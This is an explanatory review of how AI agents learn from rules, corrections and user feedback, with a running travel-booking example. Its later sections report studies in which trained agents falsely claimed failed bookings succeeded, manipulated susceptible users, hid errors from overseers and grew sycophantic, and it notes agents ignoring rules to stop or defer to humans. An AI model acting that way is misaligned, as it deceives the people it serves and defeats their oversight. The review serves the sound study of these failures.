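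GRASP also improved the other four models on this benchmark by 17 to 40 points. On a second version of the benchmark, it led on only three of the five models. In other settings, it gained 28 points on household tasks and 21 on shopping, but less than one point on open-ended work with an operating system. GRASP seems to need recurring tasks with answers a program can check.

In GRASP, the benchmark supplies the right answers and a model works out what went wrong, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well people explain mistakes. An organisation could still apply the same test to instructions that its staff propose. It would need a few dozen past cases with agreed verdicts and a way to replay them without buying real tickets. It would also have to pay for the runs. GRASP used about 411 to test each round of proposals.

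### Whether agents follow written rules

The best evidence on written rules comes from programming, where many projects include an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents read before starting work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Model-written files lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and raised costs by more than 20%.

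Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with 17 tasks and 288 runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. When Khatri examined the near misses, the agents had lacked programming skill rather than facts about the project. A warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes did seem to help, as Claude Code ran the suite 2.44 times per task with the warning and 3.67 times without it. This finding was exploratory and came from a handful of tasks.

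These studies counted a task as solved if the finished code passed hidden tests. Such tests don't usually measure whether the agent followed a project's conventions, so code can pass while breaking them. The results suggest that an instruction file shouldn't be expected to make an agent more capable, but they don't show that it is useless for conveying a standard. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally did follow the instructions, and recommend including only specific requirements that the project's other documents don't already give.

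Studies that measured compliance directly found that it varied widely. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) turned 4,123 instructions from real projects into automatic checks. Agents followed them more often than not, but only about half of the instructions applied to any recorded change. If a rule has never applied, a firm can't tell from a lack of complaints whether agents would follow it.

The wording of instructions also matters. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78.0% of the time and conditional ones 64.2% of the time. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no difference. "Buy changeable tickets" is therefore probably safer than "If the traveller's plans might change, buy a changeable ticket", because the second also requires the agent to judge whether the plans might change. The layout of the file may matter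 less. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions that found no detectable effect of file structure on compliance, though the agent seemed to comply less as it wrote more code in a session.

Agents had the most trouble with rules that required them to stop. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Claude Code obeyed disclosure rules 37% of the time and verification rules 42%. No agent complied unaided with rules that required it to refuse the work or leave a step to a human. The rule about leaving a step to a human had only 9 or 10 valid runs per agent, so the true rate could be above zero. "Don't book above £250 without permission" is a rule of this type, so the firm shouldn't rely on a sentence in a file to enforce it.

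*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a system that turned written rules into software checks outside the model. Compliance reached 88.3% with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the model's instructions. The travel firm could have its payment system reject any flight without a change option. A program that recognises an unreasonable connection would be much harder to write.

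### When the correction is right and the model still fails

A model can also fail to use a correct explanation of its mistake. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models questions to answer. After each wrong attempt, another model that could see the right answer explained the error without revealing the answer, and the first model tried again, up to ten times. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On a set of hard mathematics problems, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the score they would have reached by using all the good feedback.

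The researchers then classified the errors that remained for two versions of Claude 3.7 on four sets of questions. In 62.8% to 100% of these errors, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model hadn't applied it. They could not find the cause. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained the failures. Preventing the models from repeating earlier answers helped but did not fully solve the problem.

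These were 2025 models answering exam-style questions, with feedback from a model. The results look better in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), in which two models revised answers with and without the user's feedback. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. A model judged whether the problems were fixed, and its judgments on these conversations agreed only weakly with a human's (Cohen's kappa 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on answers in which the researchers had planted errors, where feedback raised the share fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one.

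Feedback helps a good deal, but some corrections still fail. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model comparing two answers often preferred the wrong one. In the real conversations where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. They argue that this bias helps explain why earlier work, including Liu and colleagues' study, found feedback so unhelpful. After recording a correction, a firm is safer rerunning the case that prompted it and checking the point at issue than asking a model which answer looks better.

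### Collecting corrections from staff at Airbnb

Airbnb tried to make feedback part of its support staff's ordinary work, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agent-in-the-Loop*. (The "agent" in the title is a human support worker.) The AI system finds relevant company documents and drafts two replies to a customer, and a member of staff decides what to send. In the pilot, 40 staff in a US messaging service annotated more than 5,000 cases. For each case, they recorded:

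- which draft they preferred, and by how much
- whether they used it, and why
- whether the documents behind it were relevant
- what information was missing, such as a policy that the system had not found

Experts and a language model checked the annotations for contradictions, such as a worker marking a policy irrelevant and then relying on it in the reply. Airbnb used the annotations to retrain the parts of the system that find documents, rank them and write replies. This cut the time needed for an update from three months to weeks.

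| Measure | Before | After training on offline annotations | After training on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents among the 75 retrieved | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents that staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

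Staff also used the system's drafts 4.5% more often. The headline gains, such as 8.4% in helpfulness, compare the first column with the last. Offline annotation, done away from the live conversations, had already produced roughly half of most of these gains, so live annotation added less than the headline figures. The test cases also came from the live annotations, which may have favoured the system trained on the same kind of data.

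In one of the paper's smaller experiments, staff apparently preferred some replies that didn't meet their standard for sending to a customer. When Airbnb trained the system on the replies that staff clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When it used only preferred replies that staff had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy was 0.137.

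Timing mattered for only one kind of feedback, notes about missing information. In a comparison of about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of these notes when staff made them during the conversation and 63.9% when staff made them afterwards. Timing made almost no difference to the other three kinds, so staff could leave those until the customer had a reply.

The work took more time than "occasional feedback" suggests. The median times for the four steps add up to almost six minutes per case, or about an hour a day at the pilot's rate of 11 cases a day. The mean times add up to nearly 16 minutes per case, or about three hours a day, although for some of that time staff had probably just left the form open. Zhao and colleagues say the annotators remained as productive as their coworkers, but warn of fatigue and note that the pilot was short.

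They also report a correlation above 0.90 between the model's reviews and the human experts'. This appears to be calculated from eight pairs of average scores, one for each combination of annotation type and timing. Two reviewers can have similar averages and still disagree about individual cases, so the figure is weak support for replacing the experts with the model.

### How many checks show that a standard is met

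Suppose the agent has booked ten trips and the head of travel finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the agent gets a share p of its tasks wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks contain no error is (1 − p)^n. An agent that breaks the rules on one trip in fifty could easily have this record, because ten checks would find nothing 0.98^10 ≈ 82% of the time.

To say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, the firm needs n checks that all find no errors, where (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. This takes 59 checks for p = 5% and 299 for p = 1%. Unless n is very small, 3/n is a good approximation to the upper limit on the error rate.

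| Checks without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of finding nothing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

If the checks find one error, the firm needs 93 checks in total to support the 5% claim. It should choose the number of checks beforehand, since a reviewer who keeps checking until the figures look good will approve too many bad agents.

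The same arithmetic applies to tests of new rules. Snowflake's 33 correct answers out of 33 would put the error rate below about 9%, but only for questions like those in its test. In GRASP, an instruction that breaks 5% of working tasks has about a 40% chance of breaking none of the 18 previously passed tasks. Khatri estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in success between two versions of an agent would require 120 to 200 tasks.

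The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who notices only half of them can conclude from 60 clean checks that the error rate is below about 10%, not 5%. Like KnowNo's success rate, the limit applies to an average across all cases, so the firm should check rare or expensive kinds of booking separately. If one trip in ten is abroad, 60 checks will include about six foreign trips, and six clean checks show only that the error rate on foreign trips is below about 39%. If the firm changes the agent or the criteria partway through, it can't simply add the earlier checks to the later ones.

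Because the standard applies to everyone, the firm can pool checks across its employees. If a hundred people each book one trip a month and the firm checks one booking in twenty, it will complete 60 checks in a year. If it checks every booking at first, it will complete 300 in three months.

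## Training the model on corrections

An agent can be given a rule and still fail to follow it. Training aims to change the model's weights so that it chooses the right action without a reminder. The simplest way is to record an expert doing the work and train the model to imitate the record. But experts seldom get into the trouble a new agent does, so their records don't show it how to recover.

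### Why the agent's own mistakes must be in the data

Suppose the travel firm trains its agent on an experienced clerk's bookings. The clerk never books a hotel for the wrong week, so the records contain no examples of fixing such a booking. If the agent makes this mistake, it is in a situation its training didn't cover and is more likely to make another.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If an agent departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². If it departs with probability ε in the situations it meets itself, the excess is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost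 if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

For ε = 0.02, T = 50 and u = 1, these limits are 50 and 1. The limit of 50 guarantees nothing, because an agent that gets all 50 steps wrong would still be within it. That limit grows with T² because a mistake can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps after it. Mistakes don't always last that long. In one example the paper cites, a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction, and the same error rate leads to about 15 mistakes in 50 steps.

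The paper's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy to imitate the record.
2. Let that policy do the task.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in every situation the policy reached.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

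DAgger achieves the smaller limit, plus a constant, if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. But ε now covers situations that follow from the agent's own mistakes, where even a well-trained policy may err more than 2% of the time. Also, u is small only when the expert could recover quickly from a mistake. Even the best clerk couldn't get the money back, for example, if the agent had already paid for a ticket that allows no changes.

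In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a program to copy a human expert's steering. More laps by the expert didn't help, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Each round was one lap, for which the expert labelled about 1,000 moments at five per second, so the 15 rounds required about 50 minutes of continuous steering.

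DAgger requires the right action for every situation the agent reached, which is much more than occasional feedback provides. Dana comments on only a few of those situations, often without saying what the right action was. A user's corrections do have an advantage over an expert's records, because they concern what the agent actually did.

### Turning a reply into a change in the weights

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, describe a system that trains a model on whatever people happen to say while they use it. OpenClaw is an agent program that runs on the user's own computer and sends its requests to a model on a server. The system trains that model as follows:

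1. The agent replies or uses a tool, and the server records what happens next, which is either the user's next message or the tool's result.
2. A judge model reads both and scores the agent's action +1, 0 or −1. It can score the same action several times and take the majority verdict.
3. The judge also decides whether the new message contains a usable correction. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Leave out the bold text and numbered lists."
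4. The system adds the hint to the original request and gives both to the same model, which now acts as a teacher. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one and gives the probability of each possible next word at every point.
5. Once the system has 16 examples, it trains the model to repeat actions with good scores, avoid those with bad scores, and match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the hint.

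The scores are evaluative signals and the hints are directive ones. Most reactions supply a score, but fewer contain a hint. For example, "thanks, looks good" supplies only a score. A hint can also show which words in the answer should have been different.

The judge's instructions determine what the agent learns, and two of them would cause problems at the travel firm. The judge must treat any request for a change as a failure, so a good booking would score −1 if Dana asked for a later flight because her meeting had moved. It must also give a positive score when a tool returns a result without an error. The purchase of the £140 ticket would have produced a normal confirmation, so it would probably have scored +1 before Dana saw it.

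### What the training formula does

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the agent's answer, Wang and colleagues add two losses with equal weight:

loss = L_score + L_hint.

Let r be the judge's score and ρ the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the agent wrote the answer. Then

L_score = max[−rρ, −r·clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28)],

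where "clip" means that values outside the range count as its nearest end. If r is +1, the loss falls as the token becomes more likely, but it stops falling once the probability has risen by 28%. If r is −1, the loss falls as the token becomes less likely, until the probability has dropped by 20%. These limits prevent a few examples from changing the model too much at once. Every token in the answer gets the same r, so a bad score lowers the probability of the good parts too.

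The second loss can distinguish between tokens:

L_hint = Σ_v max[−A_v ρ_v, −A_v·clip(ρ_v, 0.8, 1.28)], with

A_v = w_v·clip(log p_teacher(v) − log p_student(v), −1, 1).

The sum covers the model's four most likely tokens at that point in the answer. For each token v, p_student(v) is its probability without the hint, p_teacher(v) is its probability with the hint, and ρ_v is the same ratio as before. The weight w_v is the token's share of the four tokens' combined probability without the hint, so training concentrates on tokens that the model was likely to use.

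Suppose a teacher wants friendlier comments on homework. Without the hint, the model starts a comment with "Correct" with probability 0.6, "Well" with probability 0.1, and one of two other words the rest of the time. With the hint, the probabilities of "Correct" and "Well" are 0.2 and 0.4. For "Correct", the difference in log probabilities is ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10, which the formula clips to −1, so A is 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6. For "Well", the difference is ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, which the formula clips to 1, so A is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Training therefore makes "Correct" less likely and "Well" more likely.

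Clipping the difference matters because a hint can make some words thousands of times more or less likely, and a single such word could dominate the update. In a separate test, a model solved maths problems with tools, and its answers grew longer during training. By the end, half of the answers hit the length limit without clipping, compared with a fifth when clipping was used.

A poor hint can cause similar trouble across a whole answer, so the system generates three hints and, for each one, compares the teacher's four most likely tokens with the model's own four. It uses the hint with the greatest overlap, on the theory that a model learns more reliably from a teacher that already resembles it. A hint containing no information would produce perfect overlap, so this method depends on the judge having already rejected empty hints.

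Other methods also use the same model as student and teacher. According to Wang and colleagues, a method by Buening and colleagues (2026) shows the model what happened next instead of a written hint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using hints to train a commercial coding model. A long coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls, so one attempt to use a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at the faulty turn, uses the model's resulting probabilities as the teacher, and updates the model on that turn only. The company gives no figure for how much this helped.

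### Training compared with memory

Wang and colleagues tested their system with three simulated users who worked on school maths problems:

- A student wanted answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, so without bold text, numbered lists or boxed results.
- A teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, which meant at least 100 tokens.
- A teacher wanted friendly comments, which the test identified by phrases such as "well done!"

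The user's first message in each session didn't mention the preference. The agent succeeded when its first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions. The table shows the average number of sessions this took over five runs using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the first column of results, one model served all three users. Mem0 and Cognee are systems that store notes without changing the model's weights.

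| Method | Trained together: average | Trained separately: student | Trained separately: assistant | Trained separately: teacher | Trained separately: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 18.0 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 34.6 | 36.0 | 17.6 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

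When the three users shared a model, training needed about four fewer sessions than memory. When each user had a separate model, training needed on average only a tenth of a session less than Mem0. It was faster for the teaching assistant but clearly slower for the student. The table doesn't include margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The paper attributes the gain from sharing to the three users' related aims. Another likely reason is that three users supply examples three times as fast, so the model had trained on more conversations by the time each user reached the tenth session. Sharing also worked because each opening message showed whether the user was doing homework, marking it or commenting on it, so one set of weights could produce a different style for each. By contrast, Dana and a colleague who likes early flights would both ask for a flight to Madrid,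 and the model couldn't tell from the request which preference to apply.

Each of these preferences is simple enough to state in one sentence, but none of the methods in the table was a plain written instruction. Surprisingly, the memory systems took 13 to 16 sessions to learn them, while PAHF can store a preference after one correction. Perhaps the small model was bad at using its notes. A better model might narrow or reverse the gap, since it would need less training to follow a note.

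The tests also measured style by its most obvious signs. In one example, a comment that read "Correct answer: 189 hours" became several paragraphs of enthusiastic praise with emoji. It is also unclear what the simulated student wanted, because the paper's main text describes a student who wants to hide the use of AI, while the prompt in the appendix describes one who wants a clear explanation and shouldn't ask to hide the help.

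With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, choosing the hint by overlap took 12.5 sessions on average, compared with 16.1 when choosing at random and 15.8 with no hints. The larger model was no faster than the small one. For the small model, using only the two most likely tokens in the hint loss, instead of four, nearly doubled the number of sessions from 10.3 to 20.2, while using 20 tokens barely helped.

If Dana travels once a month, she would wait over a year for the fifteen sessions the agent needs to learn her preference. The experiment also used eight graphics processors to serve and train a small model. Wang and colleagues argue that notes continue to use computation too, since the model has to read them in every session, but a note about early flights is short.

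*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for training. Its agent had to obey a set of complicated rules while another model, playing the user, tried to talk it into breaking them, much as an employee might keep pressing the travel agent to ignore the fare limit. The attacks cut the untrained model's compliance from 54.3% to 27.2%. After 100 conversations, training with the model as its own teacher raised compliance to 75.2%, while two methods that used numerical rewards reached 49.0% and 43.9%. Putting examples from earlier conversations into the prompt did not improve compliance, which was 24.1%.

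The rules were already in the prompt, so the model had to learn to apply them under pressure, and more text may be a poor way to teach that. But the experiment compared training against past examples, not against a well-written note. Training also had much more reliable feedback than a user would give, because an automatic checker marked every conversation. The two experiments suggest using memory for facts about a person and training for behaviour that the agent can't manage even when it has the facts.

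### A robot that learned from takeovers and practice

The most impressive results from training on corrections come from robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a model from the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The model receives camera images and a written instruction and controls two robot arms. Its training combines human corrections with the robot's own practice:

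1. The robot learns the basics from demonstrations and then attempts the task.
2. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over the controls to correct a mistake.
3. A second model learns from the results to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish. An action is good if it leaves the robot closer to finishing than this model had predicted.
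4. The main model trains on all the attempts, with a label on every action. Roughly the best 40% of the robot's own actions get "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Every human correction counts as positive.
5. When the robot goes to work, its input includes the positive label, so it favours the kinds of action that had that label in training.

The labels let the model learn from failed attempts without copying them. Simple imitation would either leave those attempts out or train the model to repeat them.

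The paper gives the amount of practice for three of its tests, each with two rounds:

| Task | Attempts per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour; success rate above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

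The number of successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half on the hardest laundry task and on espresso, compared with a model trained only on demonstrations for the task. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. But box assembly slowed down after the first round before improving in the second.

These gains don't show how much the corrections contributed. Two of the three tests in the table used no corrections, and box assembly wasn't tested without them. Amin and colleagues give corrections a limited role. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts correct inconsistently, and an operator can't easily teach small improvements such as working faster. The corrections mainly fixed large mistakes and showed the robot solutions it wouldn't have found alone, and the remaining improvement came from practice.

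An office agent could follow the same division of labour if it had somewhere to practise. The collar test is the closest to an organisation's standard, since "collar up" is a rule that anyone can check. The robot needed 1,200 attempts to learn it, and people had to judge each attempt and return the robot's work to the starting position. An agent that books travel can't buy 1,200 real tickets to learn a fare rule, so the firm would need a realistic copy of the booking system.

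Later work uses larger groups of robots. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained one model on the shared experience of 16 two-armed robots, including human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks. The tasks that took three to five minutes improved the most. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained with up to 96 robots and required no further expert demonstrations or takeovers. As fleets grow, practice may replace more of the human corrections, at least when a robot can detect whether it has succeeded.

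Physical Intelligence has also tried to make the extra training unnecessary. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's next model makes espresso and folds laundry about as well as the earlier specialised models, without further training for each task. Its general training carries over lessons the specialised models learned in use, because the data include those models' attempts, failures among them, with human labels for quality and mistakes.

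A person can also coach the new model through a task with spoken-style instructions, given one at a time, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer the robot has never used. The company then trains a version of the model to produce those instructions itself, so the robot can do the task alone. Coaching makes better use of a person's time than a takeover does, because telling a robot to open a drawer is easier than moving its arm.

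### The costs of changing the weights

Training on a new correction can damage what the model already knew, because the same weights support many skills. Fallah and colleagues measured this forgetting as the average drop from a model's best score on earlier conversations to its final score on them. The drop was 4.2 percentage points for the best training method, and 5.4 and 8.3 points for the other two. Adding examples to the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, led to a drop of 8.9 points, so keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent forgetting in this sense. Because all the conversations were of one kind, the test didn't check whether the model had become worse at unrelated skills such as arithmetic, which a note in the prompt is less likely to affect permanently.

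Reusing old examples helps a model learn from little data, but keeping them too long can hurt performance. In one of the methods that Fallah and colleagues tested, performance improved as examples stayed available for up to 25 updates and collapsed when they stayed for 50. By then the model had changed so much that its old answers poorly reflected its current behaviour. Amin and colleagues avoid gradual drift by starting each round from the original general model and training it on all the data collected so far for the task.

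That practice also makes it easier to undo a correction. Suppose a new employee tells the travel agent that refundable tickets are a waste of money, and the agent learns to avoid them. The firm can delete the lesson if it is stored as a note, but if it is in the weights, the firm can delete the conversation from the data and repeat the full round of training from the original model. This is harder when the system updates continuously. OpenClaw-RL mixes 16 examples in each update and then clears them from its training queue, and users then react to the updated model's answers. Going back to an older version removes the bad correction and every good one that came after it. To remove only the bad one, the firm would need to have kept all the conversations, and some of the later ones might never have happened without that correction.

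Training on users' reactions can also override a minority's preferences, as training on pooled annotations does, but it gives frequent users more weight. Suppose Dana makes three-quarters of the requests for flights to Madrid and always rejects early ones, while her colleague makes the rest and always rejects late ones. If the agent can't tell them apart, a late flight scores an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and an early one −0.5, so training will push the agent towards late flights for both. Training on complaints about real faults, such as a missing fare condition, wouldn't override anyone's preferences, but the judge in OpenClaw-RL gives these complaints the same score as complaints about preferences.

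One solution is to give each user a small add-on of extra weights and leave the main model unchanged. Fallah and colleagues trained such an add-on, though for a whole task rather than for one person. The firm could delete Dana's add-on without affecting anybody else, and her dislike of early flights would not affect her colleague's bookings. But the add-on would learn only from Dana, and in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on one user at a time was no faster on average than keeping notes.

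## When agents learn to please their users

Training an agent on people's reactions teaches it to get good reactions. If people can see what the agent did, check it and foresee its consequences, this is much the same as teaching it to do good work. If they can't, the behaviour that gets good reactions may not be good work, and training will still favour it.

Suppose Dana asks for a flight and the airline's site returns an error. If the agent reports the failure, her annoyed reply scores −0.5 on average. If it says the flight is booked, she thanks it, which scores +1, unless she checks and finds no booking, which scores −1. She checks one booking in twenty, so the lie scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average. The honest report would score higher only if a lie she catches scored below −29. Dana will learn the truth at the airport, but a system like OpenClaw-RL, which scores each action by what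 happens next, will already have scored the lie based on her thanks.

This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive. If it sometimes gives a false report by accident, training can make such reports more common.

### When the person sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when a person judges an agent from an incomplete record. The person sees some of the evidence, such as a log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. If developers train on these judgements as though the person had seen everything, the agent learns to maximise how good its work looks.

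Even if Dana knew the rule about changeable tickets, she could reward the wrong booking. Suppose a flight costs £140, or £180 with the right to change it. The firm values that right at 5 points and loses 1 point for each £20 it spends. If the £140 ticket is worth 6 points, the £180 ticket is worth 6 + 5 − 2 = 9. The confirmation for the £180 ticket shows that it allows changes, but the one for the £140 ticket doesn't mention them. Dana assumes an 80% chance that the £140 ticket allows changes, so she values it at 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Training on her reactions would therefore favour the £140 ticket, and would favour the better one only if she put that chance below 60%.

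Dana overestimates the cheaper ticket by 4 points. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a policy looks better than an alternative and makes the person overestimate the work by more on average. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages. If the person takes a log without errors as a good sign, training rewards the agent for hiding them.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, "overjustification", in which the agent makes the person less likely to underestimate its work but does worse work as a result. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. A person who suspects that the agent skipped the installation will reward it for printing a long log, even though she would rather not read one.

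Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the first must show at least one of these faults relative to the second. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record.) On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

A policy that looks better but is worse must therefore have increased the overestimation or reduced the underestimation.

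One remedy is to include the person's blind spots in the training calculation. In four small test cases, this produced the best policy three times and standard training never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the remaining case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the feedback couldn't reveal a separate value for each. A firm using the method would also need to know what the person believes on seeing each record, which it rarely would. It would be easier to put the fare conditions on Dana's confirmation. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many easily collected judgements based on partial records with a few based on full records, which take more effort and which the head of travel could provide.

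### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce this kind of behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had simulated users rate each of its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process with new conversations.

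In one of the four settings, the agent tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the agent badly when it mentioned the error. After training, the agent often claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if it had never tried to book, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the other settings, it learned to encourage harmful habits, to play down the risks of a harmful choice, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

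The researchers also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad advice. In conversations about personal problems, they made as few as 2% of users susceptible, meaning that these users gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Each conversation began with a profile of the user, and the susceptible users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in these users while still giving the others appropriate advice. A model is less able to target paid annotators this way because it usually knows nothing about them, but an agent that keeps notes on each user has the kind of information it would need.

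Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **Adding safety examples.** This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.
- **Removing harmful conversations.** Another model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which conversations to leave out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking test, the agent stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

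Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, since it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

This is an early result from artificial conditions. The booking tool failed every time, which no real tool does. The error messages also included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, and this may have encouraged the agent to steer users away. Similar behaviour appeared in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, still small by current standards. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that would happen with real users.

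### What real users reward

Later work has tested parts of this with real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot at Meta to get more heart reactions. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of its messages, so the researchers trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

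In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without hearts, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. If the starting rate was 0.1%, the 28% gain was about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction that training maintained them.

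When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began adding goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so the chatbot had probably learned to imitate the situations in which it received hearts. The model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal and, as noted earlier, sometimes praise a chatbot for answering improper requests. Filtering the data barely reduced this bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract it. The chatbot, a real system, learned to get a reaction without doing better work, but Han and colleagues didn't test whether it targeted susceptible users.

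People may reward agreement even after trying alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than those who chose another system to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

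In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI system at 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. But an ordinary system, with no instructions to flatter or be objective, did not score significantly differently from the sycophantic ones. Training on ratings like these might therefore discourage objectivity without necessarily making an ordinary model more flattering.

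### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

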